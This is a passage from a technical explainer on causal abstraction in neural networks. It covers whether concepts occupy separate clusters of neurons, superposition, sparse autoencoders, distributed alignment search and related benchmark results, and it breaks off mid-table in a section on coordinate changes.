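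But the right values for A and B depend on Q's original value, and a hard intervention can't depend on that value. Fixing both A and B also fixes Q, and fixing only one of them leaves P free. So the example is not a strong abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, although it could be one if we allowed interventions that adjust A and B according to their current values.

Their other example has three concepts in a two-dimensional space, where the values of two concepts determine the third, so some combinations of high-level values are impossible. Beckers and Halpern's definition already excludes this case, since it requires every high-level state to be the image of some low-level state.

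In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) found a separate problem in Englberger and Dhami's own definition of abstraction. The definition represents mechanisms as boxes in a diagram. It relies on the claim that, for any two sets of variables, exactly one diagram leads from the first to the second without using any box twice. That diagram is supposed to represent the effect of setting the variables in the first set.

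Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample in which X causes Y. One diagram feeds the chosen value of X into Y's mechanism. A second discards the chosen value, generates X in the usual way and feeds that into Y's mechanism. Neither diagram uses a box twice, but only the first represents setting X.

They repair the definition by excluding diagrams like the second. In the repaired version, no two high-level mechanisms can use the same low-level mechanism, so it covers only some constructive abstractions. For instance, it leaves out some cases where two high-level variables depend on the same leftover variable.

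Lorenz and Tull also argue that the intuition behind the conjecture depends on allowing only hard interventions in the low-level model. They say that in their framework this restriction is equivalent to having separate clusters. They want to allow other interventions, partly because neural networks often spread a concept over many variables. They add that their argument doesn't yet settle the original conjecture, because their definitions differ from Beckers and Halpern's in other ways. For example, they take ω as given, whereas Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ.

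As of February 2026, the literature contained a proof for linear models but no accepted general answer. Some authors get clusters by adding requirements. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), for example, describes constructive abstraction as the only type that can meet its conditions for realistic models. The displays show that the conjecture is false without extra conditions. It is still unclear whether it holds for nonlinear models when no effects cancel out.

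## Do neural networks store concepts in separate groups of neurons?

The displays and the equality network were artificial examples. In a trained network, nobody chooses where each concept is stored, so researchers have to find out. They have three main hypotheses.

A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers, called activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The table gives an example of each hypothesis for a layer of two neurons with activations a and b.

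| Hypothesis | Example | Consequence for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | a stores tense, b stores sentiment | Groups of neurons can serve as clusters |
| Linear directions or subspaces | a + b stores tense, a − b stores sentiment | The concepts share neurons, but new coordinates may separate them |
| Nonlinear storage | The tens digit of a stores tense, the units digit stores sentiment | Rotating the axes does not separate them |

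A concept can also trace a curve inside a subspace. It still fits the clustering rule if no other concept uses the same subspace, because a cluster may contain several coordinates and τᵢ may be any function of them.

Different hypotheses can be right about different concepts in the same network, so a finding about how one language model stores verb tense is weak evidence about how another model stores honesty.

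### Concepts in individual neurons

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, initially hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and most researchers moved on to other units of analysis.

There is still a reason to expect some concepts to line up with neurons. The MLP blocks in language models apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations before this step would change the result, so training may favor placing concepts along the neuron axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

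In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses to match verbs to subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 more. Fixing all the other neurons at their average activations should preserve the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing the chosen neurons should remove it. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, out of more than 14,000 in each layer. Earlier studies had used the outputs of MLP blocks, which mix the neurons together, as their baseline, and about 100 times as many of those outputs were needed.

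They also asked the model questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

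This is good evidence that a few neurons can control a particular behavior, but it doesn't show that those neurons do nothing else. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Groups that are separate for this question might therefore overlap with the groups for another.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found a cleaner division in the same model. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off cuts accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer only cuts it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into non-overlapping groups, and each group tracks where the sum falls in a cycle of a certain length,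 such as 2, 5 or 10. For example, the two neurons in the group for length 2 track whether the sum is odd or even.

The remainder after dividing by 2 and the remainder after dividing by 5 each have their own cluster of neurons, but months and weekdays do not. Sixteen of the 28 neurons matter for months and fifteen for weekdays, so at least three matter for both. Whether a network has separate clusters therefore depends on which high-level variables we ask about, and the variables with their own neurons may not be concepts anyone cares about.

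### Directions and superposition

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activations are approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Each direction can involve many neurons.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a network stores two features, each on its own neuron, and we rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features. But the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement with nothing lost.

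The other explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually zero, the networks learned to store more of them than the layer had dimensions.

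In one arrangement they found, two dimensions represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU replaces the negative readings with 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as if none were active. The arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together.

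Even a single dimension can store two features, f₁ and f₂, as f₁ − f₂. Suppose each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. A decoder can read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, and it goes wrong only when both are active, which has probability p². The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

1 − p/(1 − p),

or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. A researcher who tests for a concept with a linear readout could therefore underestimate how well the network stores it.

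The two explanations have different consequences for the clustering rule. If the feature directions are perpendicular, rotating the coordinates gives each feature its own cluster. If there are more features than dimensions, no change of coordinates can give every feature its own cluster, because m coordinates form at most m non-overlapping clusters. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the same counting argument about neurons. The overlaps between feature directions can still be small. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, a standard bound only requires some pair to overlap by at least about 0.015, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A high-level model with ten concepts needs only ten clusters, so superposition doesn't rule out such a model, although changing one of its concepts may disturb features that the model leaves out.

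The evidence for superposition is less direct in large networks than in the toy models, where the researchers chose the features themselves. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features to count. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition, since they can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

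### Sparse autoencoders

If a network's features don't line up with its neurons, the most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers and then reconstruct the activations from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and nonzero entries, so only a few entries are active on any input. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in the layer. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

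Clusters drawn over latents instead of neurons would depend on the choice of autoencoder, because different autoencoders give different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in another with 768 latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

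The larger autoencoders had a different problem, which was that a single latent could combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues took an autoencoder with 49,152 latents and trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but a language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

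Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they don't rule out that another method could find a unique set of features. For now, the choice of autoencoder affects which concepts appear to have separate clusters. For example, Einstein has his own latent in the large dictionary, but in a smaller one he and Marie Curie would presumably share a "scientists" latent.

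Representing concepts with separate latents also doesn't guarantee that we can change one concept without changing another. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated 382,459 training sentences labeled for all four concepts, which let them control how often the concepts occurred together. They then trained several kinds of autoencoder on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

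Most latents tracked only one concept, which seems to support the clustering rule. Each concept was spread over many latents, and it generally took about ten to identify a concept as well as possible. But when Mueller and colleagues turned up the latent most closely correlated with a concept, other concepts changed too. They measured selectivity by dividing the intended effect by the sum of the side effects on the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84 in every setting they reported, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Each sum includes seven to nine side effects, so a typical side effect was still smaller than the intended effect.

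The side effects came from individual latents, each of which affected several concepts, rather than from interactions between latents. Turning up two latents together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

This test was demanding in one way, because the researchers set each latent to five times its highest normal value. But it didn't fully test clusters, since they changed one latent at a time and a concept's cluster would contain around ten. Setting all ten to values that occur together on real sentences might be more selective. Still, the result means that correlations alone can't justify a cluster. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between being able to read a feature from a layer and being able to predict the effect of changing it, and causal abstraction requires the latter.

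### Concepts that take up several dimensions

Standard sparse autoencoders give each latent a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the representations of the days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie in a circle in calendar order, as do those of the months. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. For example, a location splits into latitude and longitude, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other.

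Engels and colleagues tested the circles with questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a question about the other day, so the circle holds most of the information these models use to identify the day. GPT-2 has circles too, but it got only 8 questions right. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't say whether more exist.

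Later experiments changed the explanation of what the circles do. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle for the month named in the question. The sum appears by layer 18, but there is no clear circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model seems to use the circle to store the month and ordinary addition to do the arithmetic.

The circle may not be a continuous scale either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days represent anything, such as a time late on Monday. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighboring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes), while a move of the same size along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. In 32,799 web page excerpts, the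 days formed seven distinct clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of context shared by all seven days.

A map τ that reads the weekday from this plane therefore has a clear meaning near seven points but a doubtful one elsewhere. The points in between are like the state (1, 1) in the equality network, which an experimenter can set but no input produces. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept like color might behave differently.

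In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for multi-dimensional concepts in general. Their block-sparse featurizers work like sparse autoencoders, but their latents are grouped into blocks that switch on and off together. The size of a block's activation indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the activation's position within the block indicates which version of the concept it is. On artificial data with known curved concepts, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each concept's variance, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a standard autoencoder can split a curved concept among many latents that each cover one stretch of the curve.

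In DINOv3, a vision model, the average block used between two and four dimensions, even when Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16. They suggest this number may reflect the spatial nature of vision, so it might not carry over to language. Their method assumes that each concept lies in a small flat subspace, and it can't be used to measure how many concepts don't.

They also reexamined a well-known group of neurons in InceptionV1, an older vision model. Each neuron detects curves at a narrow range of angles, but a single block covers all the angles, so the neurons seem to respond to different parts of one concept rather than to separate concepts. This is compatible with the clustering rule, but giving each neuron its own high-level variable would be a mistake.

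Blocks are natural candidates for clusters. There are usually too many to fit into a layer without overlapping, but only a few are active on any given image. If k blocks of b dimensions each are active, they can avoid overlapping only if k × b is no more than the number of dimensions in the layer. Treating the active blocks as the current clusters is close to Wentworth's suggestion of letting the clusters depend on the state.

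### Storage by magnitude

All of these features, even the circles, lie in flat subspaces. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a fixed number of activations as their memory. When trained to memorise a sequence and repeat it, some networks gave each position in the sequence its own magnitude, rather than its own subspace as the researchers had expected.

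As a simplified example, suppose a network stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the number 3.52. No direction corresponds to the middle digit. To change that digit to 9, we have to add 0.4, and we can only work out that amount if we know the digit was 5. Csordás and colleagues compare this kind of storage to an onion, because any direction cuts through several layers.

It was the only solution they found in their smallest networks, which had 48 or 64 hidden units. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 units learned a separate linear subspace for each position. The experiment disproves the claim that networks always store concepts linearly, but the networks were small, the task was artificial, and the larger networks behaved as the linear hypothesis predicts.

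It is harder to say how common nonlinear storage is in language models, because most studies only look for linear features. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. The restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers have confirmed for many concepts but still have to assume for the rest.

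## How does a rotated alignment map locate a distributed concept?

If two concepts share neurons but lie along perpendicular directions, some rotation of the axes will separate them. Finding that rotation is hard because there are infinitely many ways to rotate a layer. Researchers compare candidate rotations with interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's state on one input with the value that part takes on another input.

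### Swapping part of a network's state

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a certain group of neurons and then adds the third. We run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the group's activations. Then we run it on the base input (1, 2, 3), but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones. If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

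This is better evidence than a probe gives. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations, and it can succeed using information that the network never uses. A swap can change the output only if the network uses the swapped neurons.

Swaps also determine what each state of a cluster means. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues assign the cluster's state on each input the value that the high-level variable has on the same input, so a researcher who has chosen the clusters doesn't also have to choose the functions τᵢ. If two inputs put a cluster in the same state but give the variable different values, no such function exists and the alignment fails.

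Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If they match for every possible swap, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network, at least for states that some input produces. Geiger and colleagues could check every swap in a hand-built equality network with three possible objects because its 81 inputs form only 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of the swaps.

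The score depends on which input pairs are in the sample. When two inputs have the same value for a concept, swapping that value between them should not change the output, so an alignment that has no effect passes the test. With yes-or-no answers, even a meaningless alignment may match the expected answer about half the time.

### A network in which both concepts use every unit

We can change the small equality network so that its two concepts share units. In the original, H₁ and H₂ are both 0 when the first pair is equal, and H₃ and H₄ are both 0 when the second pair is equal. We replace H₁ and H₃ with their sum and difference, divided by √2, and do the same with H₂ and H₄:

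G₁ = (H₁ + H₃)/√2, G₃ = (H₁ − H₃)/√2,

G₂ = (H₂ + H₄)/√2, G₄ = (H₂ − H₄)/√2.

Together, these formulas rotate the four-dimensional space of activations. If we adjust the next layer's weights to match, the network gives the same outputs as before. It still needs a = H₁ + H₂ and b = H₃ + H₄, which are now

a = (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄)/√2, b = (G₁ + G₂ − G₃ − G₄)/√2.

All four units are needed to determine the result of either equality test, so the two concepts cannot have separate clusters of units.

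Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair is equal, and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the second pair is equal. The right answer to both is "no". If we set B₁, the result of the first test, to its value from the source, then neither pair counts as equal, and the answer should become "yes".

| State | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | G₄ | a | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
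| Base | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Source | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Only G₃ differs between the base and the source. Whichever units we swap, we get either the base's state or the source's, and both give "no". Someone who only tried swapping units would conclude that the network doesn't compute B₁.

To get the third row, we must first undo the rotation. Applying the same formulas to the G's gives back the H's, which are (0, 0, 1, 0) for the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the source. We copy H₁ and H₂ from the source, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and then rotate again.

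In this example, the alignment map φ is the rotation from the G's to the H's. The network has a distributed abstraction because separate clusters exist once we apply φ. The clustering rule is as strict as before, but it now applies to the rotated coordinates instead of the units.

The swap gives G₁ the value 1.41, which it has on neither input. The right value depends on both the base and the source, so the swap isn't a hard intervention on the units, although it is one on the H coordinates. The same was true of Englberger and Dhami's two perpendicular concepts.

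### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation of a trained network in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one by trial and error:

1. Choose a layer and a number k of rotated coordinates for the concept.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
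3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
6. Compare the output with the high-level model's answer after the matching intervention, and adjust R to reduce the mismatch.

Steps 3 to 5 replace the layer's activations with

h′ = R⁻¹(M R h_s + (I − M) R h_b).

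Here M keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to 0, and I − M does the opposite. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

Loss(R) = −Σ log p_R(y | b, s).

The sum is over pairs of a base b and a source s. The answer y is the high-level model's output for b when its variable is set to the value it has on s, and p_R is the probability that the network gives to y after the swap. Training changes only R, not the network or the high-level model. With several concepts, each gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from a different source.

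DAS finds a block but not the axes within it, because rotating the coordinates inside a block doesn't affect the swap. Finding the block is enough for causal abstraction, since τᵢ can be any function of the whole block.

The researcher still has to supply the high-level model, the layer and k. Boundless DAS, a 2023 variant, removes the need to choose k. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this variant learns soft boundaries for the blocks instead of using a hand-picked size, which makes the method easier to use on large models.

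### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks they had trained on the equality task. They represented each object by a random vector and tested the networks on objects not seen in training. The second experiment used BERT, an early language model, which had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of implication, so not playing instruments implies not playing sitars. The high-level model has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second.

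The table shows the IIA for both variables together. The last column gives the score when the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the closest map that assigns whole neurons to each concept.

| Task | Layer | DAS | Closest neuron-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (16 neurons per layer) | 1 | 100% | 73% |
| | 2 | 57% | 56% |
| | 3 | 50% | 48% |
| Sentences (768 neurons per layer) | 7 | 67% | 51% |
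| | 9 | 100% | 51% |
| | 11 | 86% | 51% |

The equality network's first layer encodes the results of both equality tests. By the third layer, DAS cannot recover the individual results, presumably because the network has combined them into an answer. In BERT, the two variables fit best in layer 9, where the score is perfect when each variable is assigned 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates. Together they take up two-thirds of the layer, so this result doesn't locate the concepts very precisely, but the score is still 96% with only 64 coordinates per variable.

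These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation. The comparison with neurons is also limited, because the direct search for neuron-aligned maps of the equality network tried only windows of neighboring neurons. It reached 60% and missed the map that scores 73%, and other groups of neurons might have done better still.

A control experiment ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large enough random layer contains some structure that a search can exploit.

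To find out what the blocks contain, Geiger and colleagues also trained a second rotation inside each block to look for the identity of a single input. In the equality network, the block for the first pair scored about 50% on this test, so it stores whether the objects match and not what they are. In BERT, the block for "the first word implies the second" scored up to 98%. It seems to store the two words side by side, and τ computes the relation between them. The clustering rule allows this, so a perfect score for an alignment doesn't show that the network has already computed the concept at that layer.

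### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Suppose a language model stores a city's country, continent and language in the same activations. If we copy the country from Tokyo's activations into Paris's, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests for both effects, which Li and colleagues call cause and isolation.

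RAVEL is now part of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In MIB's version, half the questions are about the attribute the researchers try to swap and half are about another attribute. An intervention that changes either none of the attributes or all of them therefore scores about 50%.

*MIB* also includes multiple-choice questions, such as one that says a box is brown and asks which of four lettered colors it is. The high-level model finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. The letters vary between questions, so position and letter can be distinguished. If the source's answer is in third place, replacing the base's position variable with the source's should make the model give the third letter in the base question.

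The benchmark compares DAS with four alternatives. One swaps a layer's whole state. The other three learn which existing features to swap, using neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), respectively. The table gives each method's IIA in its best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language |
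|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91% | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| Selected neurons | 73% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| Selected principal components | 74% | 74% | 54% | 57% |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 65% | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Whole state | 68% | 62% | 53% | 57% |

Learned rotations do best here, but they beat neurons by only three to six points on the city attributes. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the method that selects neurons also learns from the high-level model. The autoencoder latents do worse than the neurons they were meant to improve on. No method does well at finding the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

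The low scores for country may be partly due to the high-level model, which looks up all three attributes separately from the city. Under that model, changing Paris's country to Japan must leave its continent as Europe. If Llama instead derives the continent from the country, changing the country should also change the continent, as it presumably would for a person, but the benchmark would count this as a failure.

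*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from two extensions of DAS. They reached 89% for continent, 79% for language, and 78% or 79% for country. Both use a non-linear step during training, and Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps may find features that the model doesn't have.

### Matching concepts to locations by their effects

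DAS is slow when the right layer is unknown, because it has to train a new rotation for each candidate. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first records how each possible swap changes the network's output over many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each variable in the high-level model. It then pairs variables with locations whose swaps have similar effects, using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The locations can be whole layers, groups of neurons or single neurons.

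On the equality task, PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3% in 4 seconds using single neurons, while DAS reached 99.7% in 184 seconds. PLOT can combine neurons from all three layers, and it can move each one part of the way to its source value or far beyond it. The two concepts may also use some of the same neurons. This flexibility may explain why the result seems to contradict the original experiments, in which neurons scored far below rotated coordinates.

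PLOT's result is therefore not a pair of clusters. Chang and colleagues say it specifies an intervention, not a map from the network's states to a concept's values. Value transfer needs such a map, and an intervention on the concept doesn't provide one.

Rotation mattered more in the other two tasks. In a recurrent network that adds binary numbers, PLOT found the carried digits with an IIA of 79% in the original coordinates and 94% in principal components, while DAS reached 99%. On *MIB*'s multiple-choice questions, the corresponding scores for the language model Gemma 2 2B were 83%, 86% and 90%.

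The rotated versions also tended to use fewer dimensions. In one run on the multiple-choice questions, PLOT needed 512 of the original coordinates for the position of the answer, while DAS needed 32 rotated ones in the same layer. For the second carried digit in binary addition, PLOT used all 16 of the original coordinates but only two principal components.

Chang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using PLOT to choose the layers and DAS to find the rotation within them. This cut the multiple-choice search from 510 minutes to 25 and lowered IIA by only about two points.

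### Inputs on which an alignment fails

An IIA of 80% could mean that an alignment is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. These two problems need different fixes.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and ran DAS on each of its 12 layers. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but X + Y fitted better than the others, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

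The total, X + Y + Z, scored 100% in every layer, including those where the model had not yet added anything. This is possible because a block of 256 coordinates can hold everything about the input that affects the answer, and τ can then compute the sum. As with BERT's word pairs, the perfect score is weak evidence about what the layer has computed.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several high-level models, so that the intermediate variable might be X + Y for some inputs and Y + Z for others. This resembles Wentworth's proposal to let the clusters depend on the state. They assign inputs that fit none of the models to a model with no intermediate variables, which is always accurate but explains nothing. This creates a trade-off between explaining more inputs and having a higher IIA. On this task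 and a logic task, the combined models explained more inputs at each level of IIA than the individual models did.

Li and colleagues look for the inputs on which a single alignment works. They take inputs that the model answers correctly and link two of them if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to recognise new members of each group.

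In one test, GPT-2 Small was trained to compute "(A and B) or C", and DAS was used to look for the final answer at a point in the network where it reached an IIA of only 78%. The alignment worked for a group of inputs in which "A and B" was mostly false. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so the representation at that point could match the final answer on most of these inputs while tracking only C. This suggested that "A and B" was a missing variable, and DAS then found an almost perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the network.

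Another test gave Gemma 2 2B a list of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the name. Swapping the position worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in the middle. A classifier that used autoencoder latents picked out new inputs on which the swaps worked 98% of the time. Such a classifier could mark the states in which a map τ is reliable, though Li and colleagues only tested theirs on inputs of the same kind.

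Li and colleagues also applied the method to RAVEL, using a version of DAS that trains for cause and isolation together. For the language attribute in Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting alignment had an IIA of 14.3% on new inputs. *MIB*'s 70% for the same attribute isn't directly comparable, because half of its questions only require the answer to stay the same. They also found groups of English-speaking cities and groups of Spanish-speaking cities, and about 98% of swaps within these groups worked. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should have no effect, so an alignment that did nothing would pass the same tests. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed.

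## Which changes of coordinates let concepts be changed one at a time?

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but any invertible map could serve as an alignment map. Invertible maps all preserve the information in a network's state, but only some give each concept its own cluster of variables.

### Carrying interventions into new coordinates

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs 1 if both of its input bits are 1. Its two hidden units, Y₁ and Y₂, contain the bits rotated by 20 degrees, so the output mechanism checks whether 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂ = 2. If we undo the rotation, the two coordinates are the bits themselves, and the output mechanism checks whether they add up to 2. Changing the coordinates therefore changes the mechanisms as well as the states.

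To find the new mechanisms, we translate a state back into the old coordinates, apply the old mechanisms and translate the result forward. Interventions work the same way. Let F be the function that applies every mechanism to a complete state, and let I be an intervention. In the new coordinates, they become

F′ = φ ∘ F ∘ φ⁻¹ and I′ = φ ∘ I ∘ φ⁻¹,

where ∘ means that the map on the right comes first.

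A transported intervention can look very different from the original. Setting the first bit to 0 is a hard intervention on the bits. On the hidden units, it moves (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94) if both bits are 1, and (0.94, −0.34) to (0, 0) if only the first bit is 1, so no fixed pair of values works in both cases. Ordinary interventions replace a unit's mechanism entirely, so, as Geiger and colleagues explain, they cannot isolate a quantity that is spread over several units. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals, which compute a new mechanism from the old one.

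Any invertible change of coordinates φ preserves agreement between the levels, even if it mixes the variables together. Applying I′ in the new model gives the same result as applying I in the old model and then translating the outcome with φ, because each φ⁻¹ cancels a φ. So if τ satisfies the consistency condition for the old model, applying φ⁻¹ and then τ satisfies it for the new one.

Interventionals can turn a model into almost any other model, so Geiger and colleagues focus on sets of them that behave like hard interventions. They call such a set an intervention algebra. In it, interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable replaces the first. They prove that any set of operations that obeys these two rules and no others has the same structure as the hard interventions on some set of variables.

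For example, the digits of a number can be set one at a time. Changing the tens digit of 352 to 9 and the units digit to 7 gives 397 in either order, and changing the tens digit to 9 and then to 4 is the same as changing it to 4. Each digit therefore behaves like a separate variable, even though no rotation could separate the digits. Adding 40 doesn't set a digit in this way, because doing it twice adds 80.

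Transported interventions always obey the same rules as the originals, again because φ⁻¹ and φ cancel. But they may no longer be hard interventions on clusters of the new coordinates.

### The changes that keep blocks separate

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) determine which changes of coordinates always let concepts be changed one at a time. They start with a constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block of low-level variables and no variables are left over. They permit only interventions that set whole blocks.

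We can still change concepts one at a time after two kinds of coordinate change. The first is an invertible change, possibly nonlinear, within one concept's block of coordinates. The second is a permutation that moves each coordinate to a position with the same range of values. The permutation can interleave the blocks, for example by moving those at positions {1, 2} and {3, 4} to {1, 3} and {2, 4}, as long as we keep track of which positions belong to which concept.

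They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction on the given blocks if and only if it consists of changes inside blocks followed by a permutation of this sort. The "if" direction is straightforward. To read a concept in the new coordinates, we undo the permutation, undo the change inside the block and apply the old function τᵢ. Setting a block to a fixed value still means setting its new cluster to a fixed value.

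For the other direction, Zaghw and colleagues consider the high-level model that discards nothing, in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If this abstraction stays constructive, each old block must be a function of its new cluster alone. This function must be invertible, since otherwise two new states would correspond to the same old state. The change of coordinates therefore acts on each block separately, apart from the permutation.

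They use two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, to illustrate what can go wrong. Each variable is both a block and a concept. The new coordinates are Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Y₂ = X₂, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The table shows what happens if we set X₁ to 0.

| X₁, X₂ before | Y₁, Y₂ before | X₁, X₂ after | Y₁, Y₂ after |
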